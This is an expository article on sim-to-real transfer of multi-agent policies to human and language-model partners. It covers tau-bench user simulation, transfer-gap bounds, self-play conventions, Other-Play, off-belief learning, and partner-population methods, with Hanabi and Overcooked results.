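# Sim-to-real transfer of multi-agent policies to human and live language-model partners

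## The transfer problem when the environment contains other agents

Sim-to-real transfer means training a decision-making system in a simulation, then using it in the real setting the simulation imitates. Developers train this way because practice in the real setting is slow and expensive, and mistakes there have consequences. Roboticists have studied the method most closely, and their simulators must accurately model masses, friction and camera images. But many systems, such as self-driving cars in traffic and help-desk chatbots, act among people or other AI systems. Their simulations must also include stand-ins for these people and systems, and performance often falls when real people or unfamiliar AI systems replace the stand-ins.

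Customer service offers a simple case. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language-model agent serves the customers of an online shop or an airline, looking up orders and changing bookings within the company's rules, while a second language model plays the customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the agent passes a task only if the database ends in the single correct state and its replies contain all the information the task calls for. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the agent, tasks and scoring the same but had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer. The models were generally easier customers, and the agent passed more tasks with them. At equal task difficulty, pass rates with the sixteen simulated customers in the main results table differed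 from those with people by 10 to 22 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points between separate groups of people.

These people were paid to act out written instructions, so they were not quite customers with their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also tested a finished agent rather than training one. A developer who trains an agent against a simulated customer faces the same mismatch, and makes it worse if training fits the agent to that customer's habits.

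A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. An action here is the next message to the customer or the next operation on the database. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one conversation. A reward is a number that scores what happens during an episode, and the sum of an episode's rewards is its return. τ-bench gives a single reward at the end of each episode, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by repeatedly running many episodes and making the actions that led to high returns more probable.

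A partner is any other agent, human or artificial, whose actions affect the return, whether it cooperates or competes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, split each step of an episode with a partner into two parts. In situation s the partner picks an action b with probability σ(b|s). The rest of the environment then turns s, the policy's own action a and the partner's action b into a next situation s′, with probability F(s′|s,a,b). A policy that cannot control the partner faces the two parts combined, summed over everything the partner might do:

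F_σ(s′|s,a) = Σ_b σ(b|s) · F(s′|s,a,b)

The partner is part of the environment's dynamics, the rule by which one situation leads to the next. Replacing σ changes the dynamics F_σ, even if F stays the same. In τ-bench, the database and tools are the same for every customer, but a customer who withholds the order number leads the agent into conversations that a more forthcoming customer would not.

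Write J(π,σ) for the expected return of policy π with partner σ, that is, the average over many episodes, since both sides act partly at random. The transfer gap of π is

gap(π) = average of J(π,σ) over training partners − average of J(π,σ) over deployment partners

where the training partners are the simulated agents that the policy met while it learned. A positive gap means that the policy does worse in use than in training. The gap is only a difference, though, and it needs reading next to the level. A policy that scores 18 in training and 12 in deployment has a gap of 6; one that scores 5 in both has no gap at all, and nobody should prefer it.

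### How small differences in a partner add up

If the simulated partner is nearly right, a short calculation gives a limit on how large the gap can get for a fixed policy. Total variation distance measures the difference between two partners as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of actions. If the distance is 0.02 and the simulated customer states the order number at a certain point half the time, the real customer does so between 48 and 52 per cent of the time. The limit applies when the distance is at most ε at every step, whatever has happened before, an episode has T steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and everything except the partner stays the same.

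Now imagine two episodes side by side, one with each partner, which share their random draws as far as possible. While the two histories agree, one can match the draws so that the partners choose different actions at the next step with probability at most ε. The chance that the episodes have come apart by step t is therefore at most εt. Until they come apart they earn identical rewards, and afterwards the rewards at any step differ by at most 1. The expected difference at step t is then at most εt, and the sum over the episode gives

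|J(π,σ_sim) − J(π,σ_real)| ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T+1)/2

With ε = 0.02 and T = 20, the limit is 0.02 × 210 = 4.2, out of a possible 20. It grows with the square of the episode length, reaching 16.4 out of 40 at 40 steps. A two per cent mismatch, which would look excellent in a one-step comparison, therefore allows a loss of about a fifth of the return over 20 steps and two fifths over 40.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the drift after t steps is at most t times the sum of the error in the dynamics model, the error in the partner model, and the error from changes in the policy itself. Their training method uses this result to decide how many simulated steps to run with a model of each partner before asking the actual partner for its action, with fewer steps when the model's error is larger. This works for software partners that can answer at any moment, but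 a human partner could not answer for every simulated situation.

The figure of 4.2 is a worst case. To reach it, the partners would have to differ by the full two per cent at every step, and any single difference would have to turn all later rewards from 1 to 0. A customer who gives the order number one message late does not cause such a loss, because the agent can ask again. Even without any recovery, 4.2 is slightly too high, because the chance that the partners' behaviour has differed by step t is at most 1 − 0.98^t, and summing that over the steps gives 3.7. Where the only reward comes at the end, as in τ-bench, twenty customer turns at ε = 0.02 could lower the pass rate by at most 33 percentage points.

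However, the condition on ε is demanding, because it has to hold in every situation the policy can bring about, including those missing from the data used to check the simulator. An ε of two per cent is also optimistic for people. At 20 steps, the simple limit exceeds 20 once ε passes about 9.5 per cent, and beyond that point it is uninformative. If the partner's "action" is the exact wording of a message, two people will hardly ever choose the same one, so ε is close to 1. The calculation explains why small errors can matter in long interactions, but it cannot show that a particular simulated customer is accurate enough.

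### The physical gap and the partner gap

In robotics the usual sim-to-real gap comes from F, for example because the floor is more slippery than in the simulator or the motor responds late. An engineer can often measure such a quantity, or train over a range of values wide enough to include the true one (domain randomisation). Unlike a floor, a partner may have expectations about the agent and may change its behaviour after a bad experience with it. Nobody knows which parameters to vary to produce the full range of human customers.

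Both gaps lower the score, and in the bound of Zhang and colleagues the two errors add, so an experiment that changes the physics and the partner together cannot show how much of a drop each caused. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, ran such an experiment with a humanoid robot. In their bottle relay task, a partner sets a bottle down at a halfway point, and the robot walks up, grasps it, carries it to a target and puts it there. The policy learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, from demonstrations that people gave by steering virtual humanoids. The partner in the simulated test was a second humanoid replaying recorded human-steered movements, while the partner in the physical test was a person who varied where and when they set the bottle down. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 simulated trials and 7 of 10 physical ones.

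Ten trials in each setting are too few to show whether the policy does worse with a human partner than in simulation. If four failures were scattered at random over the twenty trials, a split at least as uneven as the observed three to one would occur 58 per cent of the time. The results are consistent with anything from no gap to a loss of about half. Detecting a true fall from 90 to 70 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about sixty trials in each setting. The test does show that a policy with no real-world training data can work with a human partner about a third of the time, even on a pessimistic reading of its seven successes in ten (the 95 per cent interval starts at 35 per cent), and it may work nearly as often as in simulation.

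Yu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to physical causes: perception, object shape and contact between hand and bottle. That is plausible, because the relay requires little coordination and the partner's work ends once the bottle is on its spot. Direct handover, in which robot and partner must coordinate their timing and position, already went much worse in simulation, where the same type of policy fully succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Yu and colleagues chose the relay for the physical test. Two further conditions, a physical robot partner and a person steering the partner in simulation, would separate the physical causes from those due to the partner. The τ-bench comparison avoids this problem because only the customer changes.

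Some gaps involve both the physical dynamics and the other agents. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained teams of small wheeled robots that carry blocks and fold out ramps to build structures. In the training simulator, all the robots start and finish their actions together. Real robots finish at different times. Driving forward one block takes perhaps a second from a standstill and less for a robot already moving, and a turn takes longer. When one robot is ready for its next decision, a teammate may be halfway through its last action and not where the policy learned to expect it. A late action would only delay a robot working alone, but in a team it also disrupts the other robots. The teammate's policy is the same as in training, so σ has not changed in the sense of intentions, but the combined dynamics have.

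With a standard learning algorithm, the robots completed a cooperative building task in 97 per cent of episodes in the training simulator, but in only 47 per cent in a second, more realistic simulator where actions finish at different times. Randomly replacing 30 per cent of the actions with a stop during training raised the second figure only to 50 per cent. Starting new training episodes from situations that had come up in the second simulator raised it to 67 per cent, and combining the two methods raised it to 77 per cent. Each second-simulator figure comes from 30 episodes across three training runs, and the baseline varied a great deal between runs. None of the figures were measured on physical robots. Zhao and colleagues use "sim-to-real" for the step from one simulator to the other, and report the physical robots' behaviour through examples and video. The most effective remedy needs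 a sample of the situations that arise in the target environment, which with human partners means recordings of people playing with the policy.

### Where existing accounts place the partner

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) gives a unified account of the problem for agents built on large general-purpose models. It defines a policy's gap as its score in simulation minus its score in reality and divides the causes into four: what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the environment moves from one situation to the next, and what reward the agent receives. The transfer gap above is the special case in which only the partner changes. The scheme has no separate category for partners, and the paper's main example shows this limitation. When the user's instruction came in Chinese instead of English, the rate of faulty tool calls rose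 from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent for GPT-5 and from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but then copied Chinese words into fields that required English ones. The paper classes this as an observation problem, which is reasonable for a single message.

A whole conversation is harder to classify under just one of the four headings. An impatient customer writes different messages, answers the same question differently and may leave before the task is done, so impatience changes observation, transition and reward together. The remedies that Liu and colleagues recommend, such as adding typing errors to the user's text or making tools time out, vary these parts separately and leave the simulated customer as patient as before. Their account is a useful research agenda for tools and interfaces, but for partners it needs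 a fifth heading, or at least a warning that the four are not independent.

In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) separate two uses of a simulator. A researcher who wants to solve a simulator, for example to find the strongest Go player, may run a thousand copies at once, reset them to any position and keep the best policy. A researcher who uses a simulator as a proxy for learning in deployment should not do any of this, because in deployment there is only one world, it can't be reset, and rewards lost while learning count. Vandergrift and colleagues treat sim-to-real transfer as a third use and see no confusion there about the simulator's role. That is probably right for physical robots, but confusion is easy to find with simulated people. Zhou and colleagues observe that developers frequently assume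 simulated users are faithful without checking. A high score with a simulated customer shows that the agent has solved that simulation. Whether the score predicts anything about real customers depends on how closely the simulation resembles them, which only a test with people can establish.

Even if the tools and physics stay the same, a transfer gap can open in four ways. First, if the training partners are copies of the policy itself, they can settle on private conventions, which are arbitrary habits that fail with a partner who doesn't share them. Second, developers can avoid this by fitting the training partner to human data or having a language model play the person, but then they depend on a model of people that may be unfaithful. Third, the policy can over-fit to the simulated partner by exploiting even small errors in that model, because training favors whatever policy scores highest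 with that partner. Fourth, there may be no single real partner to simulate. People differ, a company can replace the language model behind its service, and both may change their behavior in response to the policy, so the policy may partly shape how its partners behave after a month of use.

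## Private conventions learned in self-play

In self-play, a policy trains with copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to show how this produces private conventions. Two players each pull one lever without talking beforehand. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward. Otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

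Suppose a learner controls both players. A lever is worth its payment times the probability that the other player pulls it. Early in training, when both players choose almost at random, each 1.0 lever is worth about 0.10 and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. By chance, one of the 1.0 levers will be worth slightly more than the others. Training makes both players pull it more often, which raises its value further, until both always pull it and score a perfect 1.0. A second training run follows the same process but has only a one-in-nine chance of ending on the same lever. If we pair one player from each run, they average 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. The transfer gap is 0.89, although nothing in either run could have revealed a fault in its policy.

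A player who expects to be paired with a stranger can reason from symmetry instead. Any argument for pulling a particular 1.0 lever applies equally to the other eight, whereas the 0.9 lever is unique. Two players who both see this will pull it and earn 0.9. Self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, because an agent and its copy can coordinate on a 1.0 lever and earn a tenth of a point more. The symmetry argument holds only if the players share no labels for the levers. Two people facing a numbered row might both pull number one, so Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such cues.

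### Why chess and Go escape the problem

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, none of which needed to practise with their eventual human opponents. In their two-player forms these games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play, if it converges, reaches an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same expected return, v. The first player's equilibrium policy π earns at least v against any opponent, and the second player's equilibrium policy holds any opponent to at most v. Take π from one training run and the second player's policy σ′ from another:

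v ≤ J(π,σ′) ≤ v

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies from separate training runs are interchangeable because every pairing of them has the same expected result, the game's value v. The runs may have learned different openings or bluffing habits, but this mismatch doesn't lower either side's expected return. Human mistakes can only raise the policy's expected return above v. These guarantees hold only if training reaches equilibrium, since an unfamiliar opponent may be able to exploit a policy that has stopped short of it.

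Games with shared interests lack this protection. In the lever game, "both pull lever 1" and "both pull lever 2" are equilibria worth 1.0 each, but the players earn nothing if one pulls lever 1 and the other pulls lever 2. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares the effect of a human mistake in two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, it expects the human to help it reach 8 points, but gets 1 when the human errs.

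Adding a third player can bring the problem back even in a zero-sum game. Suppose Ann and Bill each choose heads or tails, and each takes a point from Carl whenever they match. Ann and Bill are playing a lever game with each other. Team video games have this structure too. Self-play agents have done well alongside human teammates in two of them, Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the agents' individual skill may explain those results.

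### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, keeps self-play but stops the two players from relying on a common set of labels. A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's situations, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry, while swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Write Φ for the set of all symmetries and φ(π₂) for the second player's policy after relabelling φ. Self-play maximises J(π₁,π₂), whereas Other-Play maximises

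J_OP(π) = average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Let q be the probability that the policy pulls the 0.9 lever. Whichever 1.0 lever the policy favours, random relabelling spreads the partner's remaining probability 1 − q evenly over all nine. The objective becomes

J_OP = 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

The expected score is 0.11 at q = 0, the same as when agents from two separate self-play runs are paired, and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at q = 1. At the start of every episode, the training program draws a random relabelling for each player and applies it to both the player's observations and its actions. Across thirty runs of the lever game, Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and scored as well with agents from other runs as with their own training partners.

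The designer has to supply the symmetries in advance. This is easy in a card game with interchangeable suits, but nobody has a list of symmetries for a conversation with a customer. Even a complete list may leave more than one optimal plan. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a game in which two players try to pick the same one of two levers, twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match in the first round, both can repeat their choice or both can switch. Either plan is optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will never match a partner who switches.

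### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes conventions by changing how a player interprets its partner's past actions. If a partner says that a card is green, the rules guarantee that this is true, so the colour is grounded information. If the two also have a habit of mentioning only cards that are ready to play, the player learns that it should play the card, but this inference depends on the habit.

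Off-belief learning begins with a fixed policy π₀, typically one that acts at random, and learns a new policy π₁. At each step the player estimates what it cannot see as if π₀ had chosen every action so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected return, assuming that everyone will follow π₁ from then on, which lets it plan for a competent partner. A random partner's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond the hint's literal content, so private codes cannot form.

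Hu and colleagues test self-play and off-belief learning in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. Alice can signal with a light bulb for free, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Self-play pairs learn a code for the bulb and earn 10. About half the runs learn the opposite code, so pairs from different runs get +10 or −10 and average around zero. In off-belief learning, Bob treats the bulb as random, so guessing has an expected value of zero and he takes the 0.5. For Alice, the bulb is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Agents from separate runs all remove the barrier and earn 5 when paired with one another.

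The learned policy can serve as the π₀ for another round of training, which produces a "level 2" policy. This policy is trained on the assumption that its partner has been sharing useful facts, and further levels repeat the process. Hu and colleagues prove that each starting policy leads to a single result when the degree of randomness in action choice is fixed, so separate runs should agree without a list of symmetries.

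However, the proof requires the players to take turns. When both act at once in a single round, as in the lever game, off-belief learning is identical to self-play. The paper suggests giving simultaneous moves an artificial order, but with a random π₀ this would earn only 0.11 in the lever game, because against a random partner every 1.0 lever has a slightly higher expected payoff than the 0.9 lever.

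### Scores in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and in the two-player game each player holds five. The team tries to play every colour in ascending order and earns a point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and under the usual scoring it gets zero if it loses all three.

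Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so strong teams give them extra meanings. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI research, warned that a high self-play score is of little use if teammates have to follow the policy exactly. The scores below support this. SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) was the leading self-play method in 2020. The prediction task trains the agent to judge which of its own cards it can safely play or discard. The human model is a policy that Hu and colleagues fitted to games from an online platform.

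| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | – |
| SAD + prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | – |
| SAD + prediction task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | – |
| Other-Play, 2021 version | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

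The four SAD variants have almost identical self-play scores, even though their cross-play scores span 20 points. In one failing pair of SAD agents, the first used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The cross-play scores for these four variants are averages over twelve models with four network designs, while the other three rows use five runs of a single design, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

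Other-Play makes the colours interchangeable but does not stop agents from giving number hints a special meaning. In Hanabi, its runs consistently converged on number-based signals, which helps agents from different runs understand each other. With a partner that Hu and colleagues had pushed towards colour-based signals, the 2021 Other-Play agents scored only 4.05, while level 4 of off-belief learning scored 21.78. Teams using level 1 of off-belief learning, which relies on literal hints alone, scored nearly 21 points.

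Hu and colleagues (2020) also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent for teams with the self-play agent. These averages include points from games in which the team lost all its lives, so both agents look better than they would under the table's scoring. The self-play agent was one of the better ones, scoring 20.99 in cross-play with other runs of the same design. Good cross-play between training runs was evidently not enough for good play with people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier studies, including one in which people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one with a similar score.

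The cross-play problem in Hanabi now looks easier than it did in 2020. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with ordinary self-play but a larger bonus for keeping their choices random, then had them always take their most probable action after training. The agents' cross-play scores in Hanabi almost equalled their self-play scores and beat those of all earlier specialised methods. With a large enough bonus, committing to one of several equally good options loses more reward than it gains, so every run ends at the same policy.

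That policy is not necessarily good. It tends towards whatever works with a nearly random partner, which in the lever game would again favour the 1.0 levers. Forkel and colleagues found the same weakness in Yokai, another cooperative game with hidden information. When the bonus was high enough to make all runs agree, the runs learned an extremely poor policy.

Researchers use separate runs of one program to stand in for agents built by different teams. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this substitution for Other-Play in Yokai by varying the network design and training details. Agents averaged 4.89 with others from the same implementation and 4.85 with those from different ones. This supports the substitution for Other-Play in one game, although the comparison excludes half of the 22 implementations, whose agents played poorly even with themselves.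 Dissimilar language models also seem able to play Hanabi together. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself and o4-mini 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. These models' scores don't collapse in mixed teams as the SAD agents' scores do, but their self-play scores are also far lower.

Tests with people remain slow and hard to repeat. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore host Hanabi partners fitted to a large set of human games, so that other researchers can test their agents against them. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

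### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and carry the soup on a plate to a serving counter for 20 points. An episode lasts 400 steps. Both players see the whole kitchen, so unlike in Hanabi, the only thing they don't know is what their partner will do next.

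The five kitchen layouts pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook shorter routes to different parts of the job. Coordination Ring is a circular corridor in which both cooks must move in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the fastest method is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around.

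For each layout, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and split them into two sets. They used behaviour cloning to build a human model from one set for training and a human proxy from the other for testing. They then compared three kinds of agent. The first learned through self-play. The second learned in a population of agents, where copies of the best periodically replaced the worst. The third began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the human model.

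The agents from self-play and population training scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the human proxy, where they struggled even to match a behaviour-cloned agent. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the proxy, but it still scored lower than an agent trained with the proxy itself because the human model was inaccurate.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model clearly beat both others in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and below 0.01 against population training), but it was "not as strong as in simulation". Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learn to work around an agent's habits, which the proxy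 could not do. For example, the self-play agent in Cramped Room kept to one route to the serving counter, and people learned to stay out of its way. The simulated test also favoured the agent trained with the human model, because that model was built with the same kind of data and method as the proxy and predicted real people less well than it predicted the proxy.

The observed failures look like clashes of convention. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected traffic to go in one direction and kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot and sometimes stood waiting for a soup from it while their partner was filling the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model helped only because it behaved more randomly and so exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this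 unlikely, partly because population training, which should also have made agents more robust, had not helped.

### How much coordination Overcooked needs

Some differences between partners do not change which policies work best with them. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats two partners as equivalent if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road others use but not where they are going. A policy can still fail because of a difference that should not matter, if it never saw the resulting situation in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with another version of the cat-and-dog game. Alice can press any of several buttons, and each lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can therefore always guess the animal correctly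 without any prior agreement. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned about only the buttons his own Alice usually pressed.

To test whether this also explains the failures in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten in self-play with varied starting points. They repeatedly paired the agents in the second group, saved every tenth situation, and started new training episodes from them. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could learn a shared convention.

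| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with. In the others, the new starting points raised cross-play scores by 55 to 102 points, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that the standard game is a poor test of coordination. They overstate the result when they claim that the gap nearly disappears. It does in Forced Coordination, but a gap of 71 points remains in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit. The new starting points also came from games with the same agents that later served as test partners.

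Conventions probably account for part of the remaining gap in Coordination Ring. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in that layout and found that people followed several conventions. The most successful agent, CoMeDi, had learned several human-like conventions and also coped better when people departed from them. Carroll and colleagues' results with people remain valid, but their agent may have benefited from the wider range of situations as well as from learning human habits.

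Gessler and colleagues also built new layouts in which conventions matter more. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and the correct recipe changes. In one layout only one cook can see the recipe, so that cook must either convey it through a code or lose points by pressing a button that reveals it. Self-play agents invented codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with themselves but −55 with each other, because wrong dishes lose points. Training from varied starting states raised the cross-play score to only −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. An agent trained with a population of varied partners scored 46 in cross-play but only 64 with itself.

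The hardest layouts have no button, and strangers cannot rely on a fixed convention alone. They have to work out a code during the game by seeing which deliveries succeed. Self-play agents scored up to 194 in these layouts when paired with themselves, but none of the four methods averaged more than 23 in cross-play.

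## Training with varied artificial partners

A self-play agent has only ever met copies of itself. The most widely studied remedy still needs no human data, but gives the agent many different artificial partners. Developers first build a population of N partners, σ₁ to σ_N, and freeze them. They then train one new policy to maximise its average return over the population:

J_pop(π) = (1/N) Σ_k J(π,σ_k)

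The policy that maximises this average is the best response to the population. In the ten-lever game, for example, suppose the population contains nine self-play agents, one for each 1.0 lever. In a single round, the best response is to pull any 1.0 lever, which matches one partner in nine and earns 0.11 on average. No partner pulls the 0.9 lever, so the agent never learns that this lever is the sensible choice with a stranger.

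If each pair instead plays ten rounds and sees each other's choices, and every partner sticks to its lever, the agent can guess in the first round and copy its partner afterwards, for an expected score of 0.11 + 9 = 9.11 out of 10. Training with a population therefore helps most when a partner's early behaviour reveals its convention and the agent still has time to use that information. Overcooked meets both conditions, and nearly all the tests with people use it.

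### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which builds a population of partners from ordinary self-play. FCP starts with several self-play runs that differ only in random seed. It saves a copy of each agent at several stages of training, freezes the copies, and trains a new agent with partners drawn from this collection. Later versions typically use eight runs saved at three stages, which gives 24 partners.

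The separate runs supply different conventions, while the early copies add variation in skill. A fully trained partner reliably brings its share of the onions, so an agent that meets only such partners can learn to stand by the pot with a plate. A half-trained partner may never bring the third onion, so the agent has to learn to fetch it. Weak partners also leave the kitchen in states that two experts would never produce, such as a pot abandoned with one onion in it. The variety of states may matter as much as the conventions, since Gessler and colleagues closed much of the cross-play gap in Overcooked just by varying the starting states.

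Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give an example of what an agent can learn from partners at different stages of training in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. In Coordination Ring, their agent holds an onion while one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. It usually drops the onion in the nearer pot if its partner is well trained, since the partner is likely to add the last one, but walks to the other pot and completes that soup itself if its partner is poorly trained.

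However, an early checkpoint is a poor model of a human beginner. It moves almost at random, whereas a person who has never played knows what the soup is for but is slow with the controls. Earlier work found that FCP did better than training with a behaviour-cloned human model, which predicts the action a person took in each recorded situation. But in a more recent study with people, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), FCP scored less than half as much as training with a behaviour-cloned model in both kitchens.

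### Rewarding diversity directly

FCP relies on chance to make its partners different. Maximum-entropy population training (MEP), which Zhao, Song and colleagues published in 2023, pays them to differ. Let π̄ be the average of all the partners' action probabilities in a given situation. Each partner's reward at a step becomes

r + α·H(π̄)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and α sets the size of the bonus.

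However, H(π̄) combines how random each partner is with how much the partners differ from one another. In a corridor where a player can go left or right, π̄ is split evenly between left and right if one partner always goes left and the other always goes right. If both partners toss a coin at every step, π̄ and the bonus are the same, even though the two partners behave in the same way. Only the task reward is lower for the coin-tossers, because they deliver less soup.

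Subtracting the partners' average individual randomness from H(π̄) leaves the part that comes from real differences between them. Zhang and colleagues calculated this for populations of eight across the five standard kitchens. MEP's partners differed only slightly more than FCP's (0.336 against 0.309), and in Forced Coordination two of MEP's eight were nearly identical. Their own population scored lowest, at 0.299, yet the agent trained with it did best with people. Although that agent had other advantages, its result shows that a higher diversity score does not guarantee a better training population.

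Another approach defines two partners as different if they play badly together. LIPO, a method from 2022, trains each new partner to score well with itself and poorly with the existing ones. A partner can do very well on this objective through sabotage, by learning to recognise its own copy from some early gesture and obstructing everyone else. An agent gains little from practising with such a partner because no response would help. CoMeDi, the method that learned several human-like conventions in Coordination Ring, adds a safeguard against this sabotage.

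Deliberately added randomness can also be useful. E3T (2023) trains an agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, rather than with a population of partners. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next action. E3T takes much less compute than FCP or MEP, and in one of the studies below it performed better than both when paired with people.

### GAMMA: generating new partners

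A real partner's style of play may fall between those of two members of the population. GAMMA, Liang and colleagues' method, replaces the fixed list of partners with a model that can generate new ones. GAMMA first needs recordings of play, either from human games or from about 100,000 episodes between members of an artificial population.

A neural network called the encoder reads an episode and summarises one player's style as z, a list of 16 numbers. A second network, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from z and everything that has happened so far. Both train together to maximise

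E[Σ_t log p(a_t | z, history)] − β·KL(q(z|episode) ‖ N(0,I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions, so z captures what distinguishes this player from others, such as passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round. The second term uses KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to keep the encoder's summaries close to a standard normal distribution. Given a z of 16 numbers drawn from that distribution, the decoder can then act as a plausible new partner. GAMMA draws a new z for each training episode.

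The style variable, z, also helps with human recordings. If half the players circle the kitchen clockwise and half anticlockwise, a simple behaviour-cloned model may choose its direction again at each step. With GAMMA, a single draw of z can produce a partner that keeps going clockwise. To make the partners more like people, Liang and colleagues encode a few human games, average the resulting z values, and sample new partners near that average. They also train the model a little further on the same games.

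They tested nine agents with 80 people recruited online, in one-minute games. One kitchen was Counter Circuit. The other was a new variant, Multi-strategy Counter, in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The average scores with people were:

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
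| GAMMA built on FCP | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA built on CoMeDi | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA built on MEP | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Behaviour-cloned human model | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA built on human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA built on MEP, aimed at people | 91.1 | 93.1 |

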